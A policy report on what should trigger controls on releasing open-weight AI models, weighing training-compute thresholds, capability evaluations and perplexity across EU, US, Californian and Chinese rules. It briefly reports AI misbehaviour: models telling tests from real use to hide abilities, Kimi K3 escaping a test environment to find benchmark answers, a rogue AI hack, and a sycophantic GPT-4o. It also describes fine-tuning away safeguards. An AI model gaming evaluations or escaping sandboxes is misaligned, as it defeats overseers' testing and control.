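# Metrics for triggering controls on open-weight AI releases: capability evaluations, training compute and perplexity

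## What open-weight release is and what a release trigger must do

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Its developer cannot take it back once it is published. A government or company that wants to keep dangerous models out of general circulation therefore has to decide before publication, and if it wants to decide by rule, it needs a measurement to identify the models that call for outside testing, delay or refusal. The three main candidates are the amount of computation used in training, the results of tests for dangerous abilities, and perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Some critics think no such measurement is adequate.

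### Weights, training and access

A language model is a large neural network, made of layers of simple units joined by connections of varying strength. The numbers that set those strengths are called weights, or parameters. Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion weights, according to Reuters' *China's Moonshot unveils world's largest open AI model* (2026). The network takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes which token is likely to come next. The weights contain what the model has learned, so anyone with the weights file and enough hardware can run the model.

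*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers produce the weights in stages. During pretraining, an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the network's errors on billions or trillions of examples. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and produces a base model, which has broad knowledge but is awkward to use. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant or an agent. It includes fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of chosen examples, and reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that people prefer or that pass a program's check, such as a correct sum or working code. Developers also use post-training to make a model refuse harmful requests.

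Post-training can change a model a great deal. In October 2026, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is Kimi K3 with much more post-training. Constantin (2026) reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that K3 solved 33.3% of the tasks on Moonshot's in-house test of exploiting real software flaws, while K3.1 Pro solved 81%. K3.1 Pro scored higher even though Moonshot had removed cyberattack material from its training. A version trained with that material solved 90.5%.

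A developer can let people use a model without giving them the weights. Users send text to the company's servers and get text back through a website or an API, an interface for other programs. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) sets out a spectrum of access that runs from systems a company keeps for itself, through hosted services like these, to the publication of weights, data and code together. An open-weight release makes the weights public but need not include the training data or code. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, uses "open source" for releases that include all three. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that none of sixteen notable open releases came with the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. The distinction matters little for a rule about dangerous models, because the weights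 alone are enough to run and alter the model.

Most of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared them on 3 December 2026. Kimi K3.1 Pro led, with a score that a closed model had reached about three months earlier, and Amazon's Ergo was the top American open-weight model. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) also lists Z.AI's GLM, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen among the capable Chinese families. It argues against an American ban on open weights, which Washington debated in 2026.

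### What publication takes away

Moonshot put K3.1 Pro on its own servers on 23 October 2026 and published the weights on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, on 4 November (TechNode, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*, 2026). During the twelve days in between, Moonshot could have altered the model, restricted it or switched it off. It had used this kind of control in July, when it stopped taking new subscribers three days after unveiling K3 because demand had exceeded its computing capacity (Krywko, *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, 2026). Once the weights are published, other organisations can host the model themselves, and Moonshot can control only the version on its own servers.

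The first control a developer loses when it releases a model's weights is the ability to recall the model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) compares two releases by OpenAI. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the earlier version. It could not do this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model downloaded more than three million times a month. A developer can delete its own copy of the weights, but it has no reliable way to stop people from using or sharing other copies.

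Monitoring and account bans also depend on the server. A company that runs a closed model can check who its customers are, look for patterns of abuse and cut off abusers. When someone runs a downloaded model on their own machine, the developer can't see how they use it and has no account to close.

Open-weight release also removes safeguards, although less completely. Many developers surround a model with filters that block harmful requests or answers, and anyone who holds the weights can leave the filters out. Refusals trained into the model are a little harder to remove, but further fine-tuning removes them. *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models* (Casper, 2025) counts about 7,000 models on Hugging Face that people had fine-tuned specifically to lack safeguards, and estimates that current defences withstand at best a couple of hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk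 Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out that one competent team can strip a model's safeguards and republish it, so other users don't need the skill to do this themselves.

Some protection survives the release of a model's weights. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, removable safeguards have some value against accidents and unsophisticated misuse. Filtering hazardous material out of the training data, as Moonshot partly did, lasts better because a user cannot reactivate a skill the model never learned. But a user can still give the model the missing information while it is running, for instance through a search tool. Licences restrain people who care about breaking them. The GLM-5.3 licence requires a security review from companies with revenue above $10 billion, and Lambert notes that courts have not tested many such terms.

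Closed models are also far from secure. People find prompts that get round their refusals, and some companies' own fine-tuning services have let customers undo the safety training. But unlike the developer of an open-weight model, a company that discovers such a problem in its closed model can still respond. Tse and colleagues conclude that a rule should treat an open-weight model as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a closed one.

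### Triggers and controls

A trigger is a measured value at which a rule begins to apply to a model. A control is what the rule then requires: a report to a regulator, outside testing, staged access, delay, or a bar on release. People often argue about the two as if they were one thing, but a number that is a poor measure of danger may still be good enough to decide which developers have to file a report.

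The framework by Tse and colleagues, developed jointly by Concordia AI, a social enterprise concerned with AI safety, and Z.AI, the developer of the GLM models, sorts models into three zones by risk. In the green zone, the developer publishes the weights with documentation and some follow-up. In the yellow zone, it restricts or staggers access, for example by admitting vetted researchers first or by offering the model only through an API while it decides whether to release the weights. In the red zone, it suspends the release. The framework gives Z.AI's GLM-5.3 as an example of staged release. Selected security partners first tested the model in controlled settings. Z.AI then widened access through an API and published the weights only after it had finished its safety evaluations.

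How accurate a trigger must be depends on the control it sets off. Suppose developers propose to release a hundred models in a year, two of which are dangerous, and a crude metric flags twenty, including those two. If a flag leads to outside testing, eighteen harmless models undergo unnecessary tests. If it leads to refusal, the public loses those eighteen models. The same metric is therefore tolerable as a trigger for testing but very hard to defend as grounds for refusing release.

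A trigger for closer scrutiny can tolerate false alarms but not misses. If a crude metric flags twenty models but catches only one of the two dangerous ones, the other never reaches the testers, however good their tests are. A trigger for refusing release can tolerate few errors of either kind.

### Two kinds of error

A dangerous model that a release trigger misses may cause harm in ways that nobody tested for. The research group Epoch AI reported in *Open-weight models* in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working one-click attacks on six releases. The browser's developers had published the fixes but not yet delivered them to users, so the attacks worked on software that people were still running. Z.AI may still have been right to publish the model's weights, since defenders can use the same skill to find out which fixes are urgent. But if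 publishing them was a mistake, Z.AI could no longer correct it by withdrawing the weights, because they were already public by the time of Epoch AI's report.

Holding back a harmless model also harms people, though they are harder to identify. Some safety research requires direct access to the weights. Organisations with confidential data may need a model that runs on their own premises, and security teams want one they can adapt and run themselves. Speakers of languages that large companies neglect rely on others being free to fine-tune models for those languages.

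Let *p* be the probability that a model at the trigger value is dangerous, *H* the harm from releasing a dangerous model, and *D* the loss from holding back a safe one. Holding the model back is the better choice when *pH* is greater than (1 − *p*)*D*, or equivalently when *p* is greater than *D*/(*D* + *H*). If *H* is twenty times *D*, holding it back is justified when the probability of danger exceeds 1/21, or about 4.8%.

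Irreversibility raises *H* and lowers *D*. A regulator that has wrongly held back a model can allow its release as soon as better evidence arrives, so the loss is limited to the delay. A wrongly released model remains available for as long as copies exist, and *H* has to include uses nobody has thought of yet.

That is a good reason to lean towards caution, but not a conclusive one. If an equally capable model is already available for download, holding back another one prevents little, and *H* is small. *D* can also grow. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which waiting for conclusive data leaves society exposed, while acting too early can entrench measures that do not work. If nobody repeals a rule, the delay it causes becomes a permanent loss. They also warn that successive releases can add up to a large risk even when each adds only a small, seemingly acceptable amount.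 A trigger applied to one model at a time will not catch this.

### Five tests for a trigger

Five questions follow from all this, and a metric can do well on some of them and badly on others.

1. Does it track danger? Models with higher readings should be the ones that can do more harm. Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro share a pretraining run, so a number that is final when pretraining ends cannot tell them apart, although their scores at exploiting software flaws are far apart.

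2. Is it known before release? A result that arrives after publication can inform the decision about the next model but not about this one. The earlier the number is available, the more choices remain, including what to leave out of the training data.

3. Can an outsider check it? Once the weights are public anyone can measure the model, which is too late. Before then a regulator depends on the developer for records or access. During the twelve days when K3.1 Pro ran only on Moonshot's servers, for example, a regulator could have run tests of its own on the model through the API. To repeat Moonshot's in-house exploit test it would have needed a copy of that test, and to find out what people could get from the model by altering it, it would have needed the unpublished weights.

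4. Is it hard to game? A developer that wants to publish has a reason to come in just under the line. Scores can also mislead without any intent on the developer's part. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, which can hide a dangerous ability, and in August 2026 Kimi K3 got out of a test environment and found a benchmark's answers online.

5. Does it stay valid for as long as the weights circulate? The file does not change, but elicitation does: the prompting, tools, running time and fine-tuning that people use to bring out what a model can do. For this reason Tse and colleagues want developers to measure an open-weight model by the most that a well-resourced user could get out of it, and not by its behaviour on the day of release.

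Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Capability evaluations test what a model can do, and the most important ones for release decisions cover cyberattack, biology and autonomous work. Perplexity reflects a model's average error in predicting each token of unseen text, and lower values are better. The perplexity limits proposed in November 2026 concern the pace of AI development, so using them as a release trigger extends that proposal. Others argue that no fixed limit on the model alone, whichever of the three metrics it uses, is the right test. They think the decision should depend on how much risk a release adds beyond what is already available and how well prepared society is for that risk.

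## The case for training compute

Governments that have set numerical thresholds in their AI rules have mostly used training compute. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) defends that choice in detail. It argues that regulators should use compute as a first filter to identify models that deserve a closer look, but not to decide what happens to those models afterwards.

### Why start with compute

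The argument for using training compute rests on scaling laws, the finding that a language model's prediction error falls along a regular curve as training compute rises. Lower error tends to go with better performance on practical tasks, and a more capable model can do more damage if misused. Both relationships are loose, because performance on some tasks gets worse with scale before it recovers, some abilities seem to appear in jumps, and the harm a capable model does depends on who wants to misuse it and how well society copes. Heim and Koessler acknowledge these limits and call compute "a very crude proxy for risk".

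Supporters of training compute thresholds defend them for their practical advantages. A large training run costs millions of dollars, so companies plan it closely and know roughly how much compute it will take before it starts. A regulator can therefore hear about a model months before anyone could test it, in time to ask for better protection against theft of the weights. Calculating the figure takes simple arithmetic, and a cloud company can confirm how much computing a customer used without seeing the training data or the design of the model. Compute is also hard to game, because a developer that trains for less time with the same methods ends up with a weaker model, whereas it may be able to lower its score on a particular benchmark without making the model less capable.

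Training compute also tracks the cost of developing a model. Heim and Koessler estimate that chip time costs about $7 million for a training run of 10²⁵ operations and about $70 million for one of 10²⁶, so a high enough threshold would not affect universities and small companies. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) argues more broadly for using compute to govern AI development, but warns that better hardware and software will make this less effective over time.

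Heim and Koessler argue that a crude metric should trigger only light and reversible requirements, such as notifying the government or running tests, and that the test results should decide what else the developer must do. The EU's Digital Services Act already takes this approach in another field. It requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union to assess the risks they create, though reaching that number does not in itself make a platform dangerous. Compute can also trigger precautions directly, provided the developer can drop them once they prove unnecessary. For an open-weight model, this reasoning would support keeping the weights private during testing, but not refusing release because of the compute figure alone.

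Some people want to use compute to make the final decision, though about training rather than release. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements, four of which would ban training above a set amount of compute. One sets the limit at 10²⁴ FLOP, another at 10²⁵ and two at 10²⁷. This thousandfold spread matters much less for a filter than for a ban, because a regulator can set a filter low and correct it later.

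### Working out the figure

The usual estimate of training compute is *C* = 6*ND*, where *C* is measured in FLOP, *N* is the number of parameters the model uses for each token, and *D* is the number of tokens in its training data. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. To predict a token, the network multiplies signals by its weights and adds up the results, which takes about two operations per parameter. The training algorithm then works backwards to find how much each weight contributed to the error, which takes about four more. The formula leaves out some smaller computations, such as comparing distant tokens in long texts.

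Many recent models are "mixtures of experts", which divide their parameters into groups and use only a few groups for any one token. For these models, *N* counts only these active parameters. The inputs below come from the developers' technical reports.

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Training tokens | 6*ND* | EU line of 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta, 2024) | 405 billion | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Above |
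| DeepSeek-V3 (DeepSeek, 2024) | 671 billion | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | Below |
| Kimi K2 (Moonshot AI, 2025) | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | Below |

Llama 3.1 405B took more than eleven times as much compute to train as DeepSeek-V3, although DeepSeek-V3 has more parameters. Using DeepSeek-V3's total parameter count in the formula would give 6.0 × 10²⁵ and wrongly place the model above the EU threshold.

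A second method multiplies the number of chips by the time they ran and the speed they achieved. Heim and Koessler give the example of an Nvidia A100 chip, which at full speed performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations in a week. At that rate, reaching 10²⁵ in a week would take about 53,000 chips. Each method can serve as a check on the other. DeepSeek reported about 2.66 million chip-hours for V3's pretraining. Dividing 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations by that time gives about 340 trillion operations per second for each chip, which is roughly a third of the chip's peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic and a believable rate for a large training run.

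The EU accepts either method, with a 30% margin of error, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. An error that large would not move any of the three models in the table across the threshold.

The total parameter count that companies announce is not enough to determine whether a model crosses a compute threshold. If Kimi K3 used 50 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters for each token, it would cross 10²⁵ floating-point operations after about 33 trillion tokens of training, but if it used 100 billion, it would cross after about 17 trillion.

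### What compute rules require of open-weight models

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 set the first prominent training-compute threshold. Companies had to tell the federal government about any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, describe how they protected its weights, and share the results of their safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³. The order let developers publish weights but asked the Commerce Department to study open-weight releases. In July 2024 the department's telecommunications agency advised monitoring open-weight models but not restricting them for the time being. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

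The EU AI Act sets the lowest compute threshold now in force that carries serious duties. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses "systemic risk", meaning risk that could affect the whole EU market. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks. According to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, that duty begins as soon as the provider expects to cross the threshold, which can be before training starts. The provider must also evaluate the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

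Providers of free and open-source models can skip part of the EU AI Act's paperwork, provided, as Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27* notes, that the model poses no systemic risk. If an open model crosses the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold, its provider therefore loses the exemption and takes on the heavier duties as well. By the figures above, Llama 3.1 405B cannot use the exemption, while DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 can if their licences and terms meet the EU's conditions.

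A provider can challenge the presumption by arguing that its model poses no systemic risk despite the compute, and the Commission can designate a model that used less. The Act does not forbid publishing the weights of a model above the threshold, but the duty to reduce risks could lead a developer to withhold them, since many safeguards stop working once the weights are public.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets its training-compute threshold at 10²⁶ operations. According to the National Law Review, any developer above that threshold must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new or substantially changed model, and developers with revenue above $500 million face further requirements. The law treats open and closed models alike and does not stop anyone from publishing weights. New York and Illinois have also enacted laws on the most advanced models, according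 to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

The AI Diffusion Rule, an export control that the Biden administration issued in January 2025, treated open weights in the opposite way from the EU. It required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but exempted published weights entirely. It also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open one, since a foreign buyer could download the open model instead. Each stronger open release would have loosened the limit on closed models. In May 2025, days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule.

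No federal compute threshold has replaced it. The Trump administration has a voluntary review of new frontier models, but *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) reports that the review exempts American companies' open-weight models.

China's draft export controls of October 2026 would require a licence to export models with more than 2 trillion parameters, according to Caixin's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026). The draft does not cover models already published, and future open releases would get automatic licences. The public comment period ended on 15 November. Until the final list takes effect, MOFCOM's official notice, *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), requires exporters to register before they transfer or license any listed technology abroad. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that DeepSeek and the Chinese developer MiniMax have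 already registered to release models openly.

A parameter count is even easier to report than compute, but it is a worse guide to how much training a model has had. China's proposed parameter threshold would cover Kimi K3 but not Llama 3.1 405B, which has about a fifth of the parameters needed to reach it. Yet training Llama 3.1 405B took about thirteen times as much compute as training Kimi K2, which has a trillion parameters.

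### Hooker's objections

Sara Hooker, then head of the AI company Cohere's research lab, criticized compute thresholds in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). Hooker argues that scaling laws predict a model's pretraining error but are a poor guide to which abilities it will have. Developers also keep getting more out of the same compute. Hooker's examples include Aya 23 8B, which has 8 billion parameters and outperforms the older BLOOM, which has 176 billion. Governments had also published little to justify setting thresholds at 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ operations. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) repeats Hooker's verdict that hard-coded thresholds are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk".

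Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker raises real problems but misjudges the purpose of compute thresholds. The executive order and the EU Act used compute mainly to trigger reports and tests, and a weak predictor of danger is good enough for that if it is easy to measure and available early. Better predictors exist, but most require a finished model and a lot of expert work. A regulator that relied on capability tests would still need a way to choose which of the thousands of new models to test.

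Critics and defenders of compute thresholds disagree less than they seem to. Hooker would accept thresholds that change as the field does and that regulators combine with other measures in an index of risk. Heim and Koessler also want regulators to update the thresholds and add other metrics as compute becomes less informative. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025), which also supports the thresholds, describes them as simple and clean "albeit imprecise".

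The reply does not address misses, which are the most serious errors for a trigger meant to prompt closer scrutiny. DeepSeek-V3 shows how a miss could happen. It was trained with well under 10²⁵ FLOP, yet DeepSeek reported that it outperformed Llama 3.1 405B, which was above that threshold, on most benchmarks. Even if V3 was not dangerous, a regulator that examined only models above the threshold would have overlooked the stronger of the two.

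Regulators can respond by lowering the threshold, which covers many more harmless models, or by keeping the power to pick out individual models below it, as the Commission does. But to use that power before a release, officials must already have another reason to suspect the model.

### Newsom's veto

Governor Gavin Newsom made a similar objection in September 2024 when he vetoed SB 1047, a California bill by state senator Scott Wiener. The bill would have applied to models that used more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to be able to shut down the models under their control, and barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

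Newsom argued in his veto message that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. The bill also ignored how people would use a model, so it would have placed strict standards on a large model doing harmless work.

Defenders of compute thresholds can accept much of this. Heim and Koessler think most AI rules should not depend on compute, and would regulate uses such as hiring or public services directly. Small specialised models are harder to cover with a compute threshold. The executive order tried to cover such models in biology with a separate threshold of 10²³ operations, but Heim and Koessler are unsure whether this makes sense. Biological design tools take about a hundred times less training compute than general-purpose models, so a threshold low enough to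 cover them would affect a great many developers. The tools' abilities also depend more on the quality of their data, and researchers know less about how they improve with scale.

A year later Newsom signed SB 53, also by Wiener, which kept the 10²⁶ threshold. Amendments removed models below that threshold from the bill, according to an analysis for the California Assembly. SB 53 therefore has the same gap that Newsom had objected to in SB 1047. Its text, in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), acknowledges that models behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation. The main change was to the control that the threshold triggers. SB 1047 could have stopped a release, while SB 53 relies largely on published documents and incident reports, and a crude trigger is easier to accept for these.

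California has since moved back towards the stricter bill. Wiener has called it a mistake that the narrower law did not cover a hack by OpenAI's AI (Pho, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, 2026). That month Newsom ordered new safety plans that revive parts of SB 1047, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The resulting proposals include baseline standards for all AI developers and a power to order an emergency shutdown, though a shutdown order could not reach downloaded copies of an open-weight model (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

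### A line that stays still while the field moves

In 2024 Heim and Koessler put the training compute of the most advanced models between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ operations. The EU threshold was at the bottom of that range and the American one at the top, so the EU covered the leading models and the United States only future ones. By late 2026 the leading models used roughly 10²⁷, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. The EU threshold has not changed, so it is now about a hundredth of what those models use.

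A fixed threshold also covers more models every year. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects a median estimate of 165 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, and 81 above 10²⁶. Many of the developers will be smaller, because computing keeps getting cheaper. Heim and Koessler cite a trend in which the computing a dollar buys doubles about every 2.1 years. On that trend, the $7 million run of 2024 would cost about $3 million at the end of 2026. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, complained on this basis that a proposed American threshold of 10²⁵ would burden smaller companies and favour rich ones.

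More efficient training lets developers reach a given level of ability with less compute, which is a reason to lower the compute threshold. Evidence that models just above the threshold are safe, or improved defences, would be a reason to raise it. Regulators have to judge which effect is larger, because there is no formula for weighing them.

The laws differ in who makes that judgement. The European Commission can amend its figure by a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation. In California, the amendments to SB 53 removed the attorney general's power to adjust who the law covers. From January 2027, the state's Department of Technology will instead review the definitions every year and send recommendations to the legislature. Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* lists what the department must consider, including whether developers can tell before training that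 the law will cover them, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify it. These criteria resemble the advantages Heim and Koessler claim for compute. A metric that tracked danger better but required a finished model would do badly on the first criterion.

### What is hard to count

6*ND* works well for a single pretraining run, but modern models go through many more steps, and the rules differ on which steps count toward the total.

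Heim and Koessler would count only pretraining compute. Scaling laws describe pretraining, and fine-tuning usually added about 1% to the compute. Excluding one small robotics model, the largest addition they knew of was 14%. People also fine-tune the same model repeatedly, so recalculating compute for every version would be a burden. The EU AI Act and SB 53, however, both include later training.

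Reinforcement learning has made this choice more important. DeepSeek reported using about 5,000 chip-hours to post-train V3, or 0.2% of the pretraining total. Turning the same base model into R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, took about 147,000 chip-hours, or 5.5% of the pretraining total. In July 2025 the American company xAI said it had run reinforcement learning for its Grok 4 model at the scale of pretraining. For a model like that, leaving out reinforcement learning could reduce the training compute counted by about half.

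The simple formula, 6*ND*, can also undercount the compute used in reinforcement learning. The model first writes many attempts at a task, which takes about 2*N* operations per token. The training algorithm then learns from some of those attempts, at about 6*N* operations per token. If it uses one attempt in ten, the model writes ten tokens for every token it trains on, and the total is about 26*N* operations per training token, more than four times what the formula gives. The programs that grade the attempts may also be large models, which would add more compute.

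The same problem arises with synthetic data, which is training text written by another model. Suppose a model with 400 billion active parameters writes 5 trillion tokens, and a developer uses them to train a model with 50 billion parameters. Writing the text takes 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and training the smaller model takes another 1.5 × 10²⁴. An introductory passage of the EU Act includes the compute used to generate synthetic data in the total, which would be 5.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. But if the developer bought the text through another company's API, it may not know how large the other model was.

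In distillation, a developer trains a small "student" model to imitate a stronger "teacher", and the student gains some of the teacher's abilities with far less compute than it took to create them. In January 2025 DeepSeek published several small models that it had made by fine-tuning existing open-weight ones on about 800,000 examples from R1. Counting only the student's own training compute leaves out most of the compute that produced its abilities. Adding all the teacher's compute would overstate the total, because a model trained on a handful of chatbot answers would be assigned all the compute used to train the chatbot. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 instead covered any model distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million.

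Open weights also raise the question of who is responsible when one developer modifies another's model. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains that, under the EU guidelines, the modifier generally takes on a provider's duties if the change uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, that is about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If the original model poses systemic risk and the modifier can't find out or estimate its training compute, the limit is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP, or 3.3 × 10²⁴, which is about as much as DeepSeek used to pretrain V3. Several developers could modify a model in turn and together double its training compute while each stayed just under the limit.

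According to ETO AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, the bill would have treated a fine-tuned version as a new covered model only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million and exceeded a compute limit. Otherwise, the version would have remained a derivative of the original, and the original developer would have had to take reasonable care that it did not cause critical harm. For a company that publishes weights, this duty would have extended to versions made by people it might never hear of.

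The EU's one-third test avoids that, but it does not cover the most common way of making an open-weight model more dangerous. Someone who removes a model's refusals with a couple of hundred steps of fine-tuning adds almost nothing to its training compute, so they do not become its provider under the test.

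## The case for capability evaluations

Supporters of capability evaluations argue that harm comes from what a model can do, so controls should be triggered by dangerous abilities rather than by something that often accompanies them, such as a large training run. Under such a rule, controls would depend on whether a model gave real help to someone building a weapon or breaking into a network, regardless of how much compute its developer used to train it.

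Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, place training compute two steps from risk, with capability in between. Testing abilities directly removes the need to guess them from compute. The resulting harm is still uncertain, because many abilities are dual-use. A model that helps scientists develop medicines may also help terrorists develop toxins. Koessler and colleagues therefore call capabilities an imperfect proxy for risk too, though a better one than compute.

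Tests can also detect what post-training adds, as they did with Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro.

### Amodei's call for mandatory testing

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended this approach in a statement the company published in July 2026, when American officials were reportedly considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), the debut of Kimi K3 had rattled Silicon Valley, and Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Google, OpenAI and dozens of other companies had signed a letter urging Washington not to restrict open weights. Anthropic had not signed, and some people accused it of wanting a ban to protect its business.

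Amodei replied that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. Those without dangerous capabilities are "a public good", he argued, because they cost nothing beyond the compute needed to run them and are useful to businesses, developers and researchers. He added that a ban on their use by American businesses would not reach people planning cyberattacks or biological attacks, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

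Amodei wants all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, to undergo mandatory tests before release. The tests would cover cyberattack, biology and alignment (whether a model acts as its developers and users intend). Amodei also welcomed industry proposals that would exempt less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities.

The statement says that open weights may carry a higher risk, but Amodei thinks testing should settle the question. Amodei disagreed with the industry letter's assertion that broad access helps defenders more than attackers. In biology, Amodei fears that a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while defending against it would take years. A capability test can show whether a model gives an attacker that help, but not how soon a vaccine would be available.

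Amodei also concedes that testing would have to be global to be effective, which means China would have to take part. This is a major requirement, since most of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese.

### From a threat to a decision

A capability threshold starts with a threat model, an account of who might cause what harm and how an AI model would help them. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers only severe harm, meaning death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The company closely tracks a danger if the model could plausibly lead to such harm, tests can measure the relevant ability, and the harm would be new and either immediate or impossible to remedy. "New" means that nobody could have caused it in the same way, at the same scale or cost, with the tools of about 2021. One threat that meets these conditions is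 a terrorist group making a known biological weapon without expert training.

The next step is to identify the ability that would remove that group's obstacle. OpenAI describes this ability in its "High" threshold, which a model meets if it gives a novice (anyone with a basic relevant technical background) meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered. A further threshold, "Critical", applies if the model could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or could complete the whole process of making a biological threat without human help.

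Researchers can't test this by asking novices to make a pathogen, so they use safer tests. OpenAI's tests cover five stages of an attack, from the first idea to the release of the agent. Some questions test practical laboratory knowledge that people rarely write down, and others test whether the model can work out from a description why an experiment failed. The company runs automated tests first. If the results are unclear, it can commission slower work, such as laboratory studies or attempts by human experts to get dangerous help from the model.

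During the tests, the researchers try to get the model to perform as well as it can. OpenAI's framework calls for testing with the highest performance settings, a version of the model that almost never refuses, and the best available scaffolds, which are programs that let a model use tools and work through a task in stages.

Evaluators then need something to compare a score with. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI built one such comparison, TroubleshootingBench. Biologists wrote out laboratory procedures they had used that were not available online, and devised questions about errors in them. Twelve experts with doctorates answered 52 of the questions. The pass mark for a model is the 80th percentile of the experts' scores. Researchers can also compare a model with a search engine or with models that are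 already available.

OpenAI sets its pass marks before it runs the tests, which makes it harder to decide afterwards that an alarming score is acceptable. A low score can help rule out a dangerous ability, but OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* notes that a high score does not establish that the model has it, because the test is only a substitute for the real task. OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as over a threshold because it could not rule this out. There is even more reason to do so for open-weight models, because a release cannot be undone if the tests miss a dangerous ability.

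The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders. The group can find that the model has or has not crossed the threshold, or ask for more research. The company's top management makes the final decision, and a board committee oversees it. A model at the High level needs adequate safeguards before release, and one at the Critical level also needs them during development.

A cybersecurity case shows how these steps work. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that its model Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the test material had leaked into the model's training data, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws made public between June and August. Astra did well again and used two previously unknown flaws. Then, in trials led by experts, it found new flaws in a well-protected browser and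 operating system and built complete attacks on both. OpenAI concluded from the combined evidence that Astra was at the Critical level.

Two days later OpenAI released the model with stronger protections, according to its *Safety overview* (2026). The company limited access to the most advanced cyber abilities and monitored use. A developer who got the same result for an open-weight model could not protect it this way, because neither measure applies to a downloaded copy.

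### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

Koessler and colleagues distinguish capability thresholds, which describe something a model can do, from risk thresholds, which limit the likelihood and severity of harm. Regulators in some other industries use risk thresholds. In American aviation, for example, the chance of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. An AI risk threshold might limit how many percentage points a release can add to the chance that criminals cause a given amount of damage.

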